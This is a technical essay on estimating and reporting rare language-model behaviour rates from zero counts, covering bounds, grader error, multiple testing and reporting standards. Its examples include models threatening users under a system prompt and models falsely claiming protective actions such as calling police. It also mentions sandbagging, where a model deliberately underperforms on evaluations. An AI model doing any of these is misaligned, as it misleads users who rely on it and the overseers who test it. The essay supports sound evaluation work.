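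At deployment scale, the few requests most likely to produce the behaviour can account for most of the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. If one type of request makes up 1% of all requests, a sample of 50 test prompts has about a 60% chance of containing no example of it. If that type produces threats 30% of the time, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the average rate.

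To forecast the worst query in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set. They transform each probability p to −ln(−ln p), plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extend a straight line through the points. They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average.

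The method can't start from counts of zero, because the transformed value of zero is minus infinity. Jones and colleagues mostly used the token probabilities of one specific harmful answer instead. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would violate.

Risk can also build up without any bad query. The chance of at least one occurrence in n queries is

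1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each p is one query's elicitation probability. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments as well, so an evaluator who rules out high-rate requests hasn't ruled out the behaviour.

### The same request at two temperatures

A bound also applies only to the decoding settings that produced the samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* compares two sets of samples from the same model and request. No output was harmful at a temperature of 0.7, but four were at 1.0.

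The counts are weak evidence by themselves. If temperature made no difference and the two sets were the same size, all four harmful outputs would fall in the second set about 6% of the time. A stronger reason to expect a difference is that lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens even less likely, and a harmful answer may need several of them.

The paper's tree search results are consistent with this. For Phi-4, the lower limit on the rate fell from 3 × 10^−14 at a temperature of 1.0 to 7 × 10^−22 at 0.6. These limits come from a small search, so the true rates may differ by less. For one of the Llama settings, however, the limit was slightly higher at 0.8 than at 1.0.

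An evaluator who finds no threats at temperature 0.7 can't apply the resulting bound on the threat rate to a service that runs at 1.0. If the evaluator samples the baseline and the prompted condition at different temperatures, the gap between their rates mixes the effects of the prompt and the temperature.

### Threats the grader misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked when a study reports no adverse events, and how many patients they studied for how long. A bound based on n accounts for the number of samples but not for how thoroughly they were checked.

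A grader's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags. If sensitivity is 80% and the grader never flags a harmless output, the rate of flagged outputs is 0.8 × p0. With 0 of 200 outputs flagged, the one-sided bound on that rate is 1.49%, so the bound on p0 is 1.49% / 0.8, or about 1.9%. At the 61.7% sensitivity Żatuchin measured for his name detector, the bound on p0 would be 2.4%.

A grader can also raise false alarms. If s is the sensitivity and f the share of harmless outputs that the grader flags, the flagged rate is

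q = s × p0 + f × (1 − p0), so p0 = (q − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this correction, which dates from 1978, with s and f estimated from human-labelled outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) reverses the relation to turn a permitted failure rate into a threshold for the judge's flags. When the judge flags no outputs, the corrected estimate is zero or negative, so the evaluator should put the upper bound on q into the formula instead. Setting f to zero gives the highest value of p0, so false alarms can't make the resulting bound too low.

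The sensitivity is itself an estimate. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known threats, the one-sided 97.5% lower bound on its sensitivity is 66%. Dividing the 97.5% upper bound on the flagged rate, 1.83%, by 66% gives an upper bound of 2.8% on p0 with 95% confidence.

If the grader finds no threats in the baseline, the evaluator has no known baseline threats to test it on. The evaluator could use threats from the prompted condition, but a grader that catches threats in a pirate's voice may miss politely worded ones. The evaluator could also plant threats in the samples. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts errors into correct records of clinical tasks and measures how often judge models miss them, reporting the most harmful errors separately. Planted threats help only if they are as subtle as the ones the baseline model would write.

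In the worst case, a count of zero is due entirely to the grader. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated quality check on a food-ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The rule of three would have put the defect rate below 3%. The judge model's written comments often described problems, but the check was set to fail only on crashes and a few fixed rules. Because the check caught none of the 23 defects, these data give no positive lower limit on its sensitivity, so no correction can give an upper bound on the defect rate.

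Asking the same grader several times adds little evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

Missed cases distort the ratio less than they distort the rates. If the grader misses the same share of threats in both conditions and raises no false alarms, its sensitivity cancels out of the ratio, and the lower limit of 13 in the running example still holds. If the grader catches 90% of prompted threats but only 50% of baseline threats, the limit falls to 13 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 7.

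### Choices made after seeing the results

Testing 20 behaviours makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. If the tests were independent and each true rate were just above its 95% bound, at least one bound would be wrong 64% of the time. To be 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold, the evaluator can allow each a 5% / 20 = 0.25% chance of error. Since −ln 0.0025 is 5.99, the bound for a behaviour that never occurs in n samples rises from about 3/n to about 6/n. For 200 samples, it rises from 1.49% to 2.95%.

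The correction has to count every behaviour tested. *evalci* applies its corrections to all the comparisons a user runs, including those the user might prefer to leave out.

If the evaluator grades the same outputs for all 20 behaviours, they can use a method that needs fewer samples, which is to bound the rate of outputs that show any of the 20. If no output does, that rate is below 3/n, and so is the rate of each behaviour. But if one of the 20 is common, the combined bound is useless for the other 19, so the evaluator has to choose between the methods before seeing the counts.

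Choosing a prompt because it shows a large gap from the baseline biases the estimate of that gap upward. Suppose an evaluator samples 20 outputs from each of 100 prompts, and every prompt produces the behaviour 5% of the time. There is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt will show the behaviour in 4 or more of its 20 outputs, an apparent rate of at least 20%. Estimating the chosen prompt's rate from fresh samples removes this bias. If all the prompts were compared with the same baseline samples, the evaluator can keep those samples, because the choice between prompts didn't favour a low baseline count.

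The baseline also needs fresh samples if the evaluator chose the input or the behaviour because its baseline count was zero. If an evaluator draws 200 baseline samples for each of ten inputs, all with a true rate of 1%, there is a 76% chance that the behaviour will never occur in the samples for at least one input, making the estimated ratio for that input infinite.

Stopping early is less dangerous for a zero count than for other results. Suppose the evaluator counts from the first output and stops at any time before a threat appears. The bound is too low only if none of roughly the first 3/p0 outputs contains a threat, which happens about 5% of the time.

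The bound is unreliable if the evaluator starts a new set of samples whenever a threat appears. If p0 is 2%, an evaluator who draws up to 50 sets of 200 has a 59% chance of getting at least one with no threats, which would support a bound of 1.49%. Extending the same sample until the bound looks low enough is also unsafe, because with enough checks an ordinary 95% bound will fall below the true rate.

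An evaluator who wants to check the results twice, say after 200 and after 1,000 outputs, can allow a 2.5% chance of error each time. If the behaviour appears in none of the n outputs, the upper bound on its rate is then about 3.7/n. Kaur proposes that laboratories register the behaviours, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria in advance, so that readers can tell whether a second check was planned or was a new attempt.

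## Reporting the result

The running example's 400 outputs give very different figures for the prompt's effect, depending on how the evaluator handles the zero count in the baseline. The last column of this table shows the figure each method would give if the evaluator drew 2,000 baseline outputs instead of 200 and still found no threats, with the prompted sample unchanged.

| Treatment | Reported value | Bound or estimate | What sets the value | With 2,000 clean baseline outputs |
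|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, Newcombe interval | 30 points (24 to 37) | Estimate with 95% interval | Mostly the prompted sample | 30 points (24 to 37) |
| Observed ratio | Infinite | Estimate | Treating the observed zero as the true rate | Infinite |
| Clopper–Pearson bounds divided | At least 13 | 95% lower bound | The counts, if draws are independent | At least 129 |
| Melded bound | At least 19.7 | 95% lower bound | The same, plus an unproved conjecture about coverage | At least 196 |
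| Koopman score interval | 15.9 to infinity | Two-sided 95% interval | The counts and a large-sample cut-off | 156 to infinity |
| Uniform prior | 16 to 2,400 | 95% credible interval | Counts at the lower end, prior at the upper end | 160 to 24,000 |
| Jeffreys prior | 24 to 120,000 | 95% credible interval | The prior, most strongly at the upper end | 240 to 1.2 million |
| Prior from an earlier model (1 in 2,000) | At least 139 | 95% credible bound | Mostly the earlier model's outputs | At least 253 |
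| Add 1 | 61 | Estimate | The pseudocount and n0 | 605 |
| Add 0.5 | 121 | Estimate | The pseudocount and n0 | 1,205 |
| Floor of 10^−6 | 300,000 | Estimate | The floor | 300,000 |
| Cap of 5 nats | 148 | Neither | The cap | 148 |
| Summed probabilities of known threats | At most 8,700 | 95% upper bound | Which threats the evaluator scored | At most 8,700 |
| Importance sampling | 7,300 | Estimate, often too high | How closely prompted threats resemble baseline ones | 7,300 |

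The Jeffreys and earlier-model rows hold p1 at 30%. The last two rows use the invented example in which only three outputs count as threats.

With the larger baseline, the ratio would be at least 129, so the original pseudocount estimates of 61 and 121 would both be too low. The capped value of 148 would also be too low, since the melded bound would be 196.

The safest headline figure for the ratio is "at least 13", which is the lowest of the lower limits and the only one with proven coverage. The melded bound is a good second analysis.

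### Three ways to write it up

An evaluator whose code contains a floor of 10^−6 might write:

> The prompt makes the model 300,000 times more likely to threaten users.

"Makes the model more likely" is justified for the tested input, because the evaluator changed only the prompt and the counts are far apart. "300,000 times" is 0.30 divided by the floor, so it depends on a value that a programmer chose, perhaps to stop the code from crashing. Readers can't tell this from the sentence. "Threaten users" is too broad, since all 400 outputs are responses to a single input.

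A more cautious evaluator might avoid the division altogether:

> The behaviour never occurs without the prompt.

Writing that a threat "never occurs without the prompt" makes a claim about all future outputs from only 200 clean ones. A service that answered this input 10,000 times a day could produce almost 150 threats a day without exceeding the 1.49% upper bound. The wording also doesn't mention that a grader judged the outputs and may have missed some threats. Readers could take "without the prompt" to cover any other prompt, although the result applies only to the baseline tested. And because the sentence omits the prompted rate, they can't tell whether the prompt produced 6 threats in 200 outputs or 60.

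An adequate version is longer:

> On one fixed input, the grader found threats in 0 of 200 outputs without the system prompt and in 60 of 200 (30%) with it. The prompt raised the threat rate by at least 21.9 percentage points and multiplied it by at least 13. Without the prompt, the rate is at most 1.8%. These limits hold jointly with 95% confidence (one-sided 97.5% Clopper–Pearson bounds on each rate). The counts set no upper limit on the ratio of the two rates.

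The opening sentence limits the claim to one input and gives the counts, so a reader can recalculate most of the table. "At least" shows that the difference and the ratio are lower limits. The 1.8% figure replaces "never" with a rate that the data can rule out.

The three limits hold jointly because they all follow from the same two bounds. An evaluator who prefers Newcombe's interval for the difference can report it, but as a separate 95% statement. The last sentence is there so that readers don't mistake 13 for the size of the effect.

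An abstract may have room only for "0 of 200 without the prompt, 60 of 200 with it (ratio at least 13, 95% confidence)". This still gives the counts and makes clear that 13 is a lower limit.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The claim that the prompt raises the rate needs a fair comparison and enough occurrences with the prompt. In the running example, Fisher's test leaves no real doubt that the rates differ, and even six threats with the prompt would have been enough to show this. But if the baseline had no system prompt, some of the increase might come from having any system prompt. A third set of outputs, with an irrelevant prompt of similar length, would test that.

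The present counts support the claim that the prompt raises the rate at least tenfold. Claiming at least a hundredfold increase would require about 1,550 baseline outputs with no occurrences, assuming the same prompted result. To claim that the factor is close to a particular number, the evaluator also needs an upper limit on the factor, which usually means finding the behaviour in the baseline. With eight baseline occurrences, the Clopper–Pearson limits on the expected count run from about 3.5 to 15.8, so the evaluator would know the baseline rate, p0, to within roughly a factor of two either way. If p0 were 0.1%, getting eight occurrences would take about 8,000 outputs. Token probabilities can provide the upper limit with less computation if the evaluator can score enough of the likely threats.

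**The behaviour is absent without the prompt.** Taken literally, this needs a structural argument, such as proof that the decoder discards every token a threat would require. Sampling can support only the weaker claim that the rate is below some threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat such claims as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator names a threshold and asks whether the number of successes in n independent trials is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below it. (They write the threshold as p0, which here means the baseline rate.)

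With a threshold, the evaluator can calculate the test's power, which is the chance that it will support the claim when the claim is true. With 200 samples and a threshold of 1%, the power is zero. A behaviour with a rate of 1% would be absent from 200 outputs 13% of the time, so even if the behaviour never appeared, the evaluator could not establish at 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. That would take at least 299 outputs, none of them showing the behaviour. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply.

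They also propose a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. After each output, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far under an acceptable rate by their probability under the threshold, and stops when this ratio is high or low enough. With an acceptable rate of 0.1%, a threshold of 1.5% and a 5% chance of error allowed in each direction, a fixed design needs 315 outputs and tolerates one occurrence. The sequential test can stop after 209 outputs if none of them shows the behaviour, which is about a third fewer.

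A count alone can't show that a model is incapable of a behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a template for arguing incapability that pairs the evaluation results with an explanation of why the evaluations are sufficient. That explanation might include evidence that the evaluator guarded against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In the running example, the 60 prompted threats show that the model can threaten users, so any claim of absence can cover only the baseline condition.

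### What the report should contain

A reader who has the following can check the claims and redo the analysis:

- **Raw counts for each condition and each test prompt.** "0 of 200" can't be recovered from "0%". The data file should hold counts as well as ratios, so that nobody later averages a substituted value as though it were a measurement.
- **The prompts and the sampling plan.** This means the exact wording, the number of test prompts, how the evaluator chose them, the number of outputs for each, and the rule for stopping.
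- **The model version and decoding settings.** McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, require sampling parameters such as temperature for full credit. A zero count also calls for the top-p value and the length limit, because either can make the zero structural.
- **The grader.** For a model used as a judge, the checklist in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes the exact version, prompt and configuration, and the agreement with human raters in each condition. An overall figure could hide a grader that recognises prompted threats and misses baseline ones.
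- **The interval method, its confidence level and whether it is one-sided or two-sided.** For 0 of 200, "95% upper limit" could mean 1.49% or 1.83%.
- **The difference beside the ratio.** The difference shows how much of the output changed, and the ratio shows how rare the behaviour was to begin with.
- **"At least" or "at most" on every censored value.** Tables need the words too, and a chart needs an arrow or an open-ended bar instead of a point.
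- **Every constant or prior that replaced the zero, and the reason for it.** This includes floors buried in the code.
- **A second analysis under another reasonable choice.** In the running example, the melded bound of 19.7 supports the same conclusion as 13. If the second analysis changes the conclusion, the evaluator should report that as a finding.

### A published case from July 2026

*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) measured how often language models claim to have taken protective actions they cannot take, such as calling the police. Lee tested eight models in 17 conditions, with 100 sessions for each combination, or 13,600 in all. One contrast compares conflicts between intimate partners with disputes and injuries in service settings such as a bar or a water park. In both sets of scenarios, several people speak in turn.

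Three models made no such claims in the partner conflicts but made them in an average of 44%, 77% and 93% of sessions in the service settings. The averages cover two partner-conflict scenarios (200 sessions per model) and six service scenarios (600 sessions per model). The partner conflicts serve as the baseline here, although this compares different situations instead of the same input with and without a prompt.

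| Model | Partner conflict | Service settings | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0 of 200 | 265 of 600 | At least 38.3 points | At least 22.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 of 200 | 461 of 600 | At least 71.4 points | At least 40.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 of 200 | 560 of 600 | At least 89.2 points | At least 49.8 |

The limits come from the same pair of Clopper–Pearson bounds as in the running example, with 95% confidence for each model separately. Melding raises the ratios to about 30, 52 and 63. But choosing these three models because they had zeros requires a correction. If the bounds must hold for all eight models at once, the Clopper–Pearson ratios fall to about 14, 25 and 32. None of these ratios has an upper limit.

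Lee's reporting avoids the main errors. The paper gives the frequency and number of sessions for every cell, and its appendix gives a 95% Wilson interval for each frequency (0 to 3.7% for a count of 0 out of 100). It reports the contrasts as differences in percentage points, with no floor or pseudocount. All eight models had lower rates in the partner conflicts, and an exact test across models gives p = 0.0078. Lee points out that this is the smallest p-value possible with eight models, and that it shows the direction is consistent but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

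The bounds above apply to the average over the scenarios Lee used. GPT-5.6's rates in the six service scenarios were 0, 0, 31, 61, 73 and 100%, so more than half of the variance in its outputs comes from the choice of scenario. The partner conflicts show no difference from either of the two scenarios with a rate of zero. Six different scenarios could have given a very different average.

Evidence about partner conflicts in general is much weaker still. If the two scenarios were random picks from all such conflicts and each counted once, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the average rate would be 78%. In the same study, another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, made false claims of protective action in 40 of 100 sessions of one partner conflict and in none of 100 sessions of the other, so a zero count in one conflict doesn't rule out a high rate in another. Lee acknowledges that each condition uses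 a single wording, but the abstract describes all eight models as at "floor levels" in partner conflicts, which doesn't fit Gemini's 40% or Gemma's average of 28.5%.

Grading could also change the ratios. Under Lee's rules, a model may tell the user to call the staff, but offering to call them counts as a false claim. Two coders independently reviewed every automated label and agreed on 98% before settling the rest, which is good for such a subtle distinction. But if they had reclassified a single partner-conflict session for GPT-5.6, its observed ratio would have gone from infinite to 88. Lee reports only that the models tested through commercial interfaces used the default temperature, so a reader cannot tell whether truncated decoding contributed to the zeros.

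The paper also compares one person's account of an incident with a live exchange about the same incident, a contrast closer to the running example. In the sexual-contact scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0 of 100 to 100 of 100. This is the most extreme result possible in a design of that size, yet dividing the two bounds gives a ratio of only "at least 26.6".

### What the reporting standards require

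Three recent documents cover different parts of this reporting problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers statistical models for benchmarks. STREAM covers the published reports that accompany new AI models, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper covers claims that a capability is absent.

| Question | Keller and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | Bukkapatnam and Karuturi |
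|---|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Accuracy on the benchmark itself or on similar questions | Results on chemical and biological benchmarks | Whether a capability's rate is below a threshold |
| How should evaluators handle uncertainty? | Choose a method that fits the target and disclose its assumptions | Give an appropriate measure, with the level for a confidence interval and the number of runs | Use an exact one-sided test and calculate its power |
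| What would count against the claim? | No specific rule in the published summary | State falsification conditions and whether the evaluator registered them in advance | Too many successes for the chosen threshold |

STREAM is the broadest of the three, but it largely lets the evaluator choose the uncertainty measure and accepts a standard error as an example. An evaluator who never saw the behaviour in the baseline could therefore report "0% (standard error 0)" and appear to meet the minimum, although a reviewer could object that the measure is not "appropriate", as STREAM requires. A separate NIST draft on automated benchmarks, opened for comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), has a similar gap. It recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov, but the two are not interchangeable when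 the count is zero.

Keller and colleagues favour generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions with a separate random term for each test question. In tests with 22 language models on three benchmarks, they found that mixed models could measure uncertainty more efficiently than simple averages. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which would help with a case like GPT-5.6's uneven service scenarios. NIST notes that the method needs more assumptions than simple averages. When the behaviour never occurs in the baseline samples, an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit drives the baseline's log-odds towards minus infinity, so the evaluator has to add a prior or a penalty and report it like any other constant.

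Published reports have often fallen short of these standards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None fully described how the evaluators had elicited the model's abilities or gave concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions. All three used versions of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the sample probably makes the industry's practice look better than it was.

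Governments have published less guidance on behaviour rates than on capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) excludes both propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Its advice on grading still applies. It recommends that evaluators use the same criteria and graders for all outputs they compare, and check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If the baseline outputs contain no threats, the evaluator would have to add some to that sample.

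*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post also from the AAIMES Network, recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclosing any relationship between the evaluator and the developer. Its example is a score of 83 out of 100 with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. The post explains the interval as the range of scores expected on a different set of similar questions, so that explanation would not apply to 100 outputs from one input.
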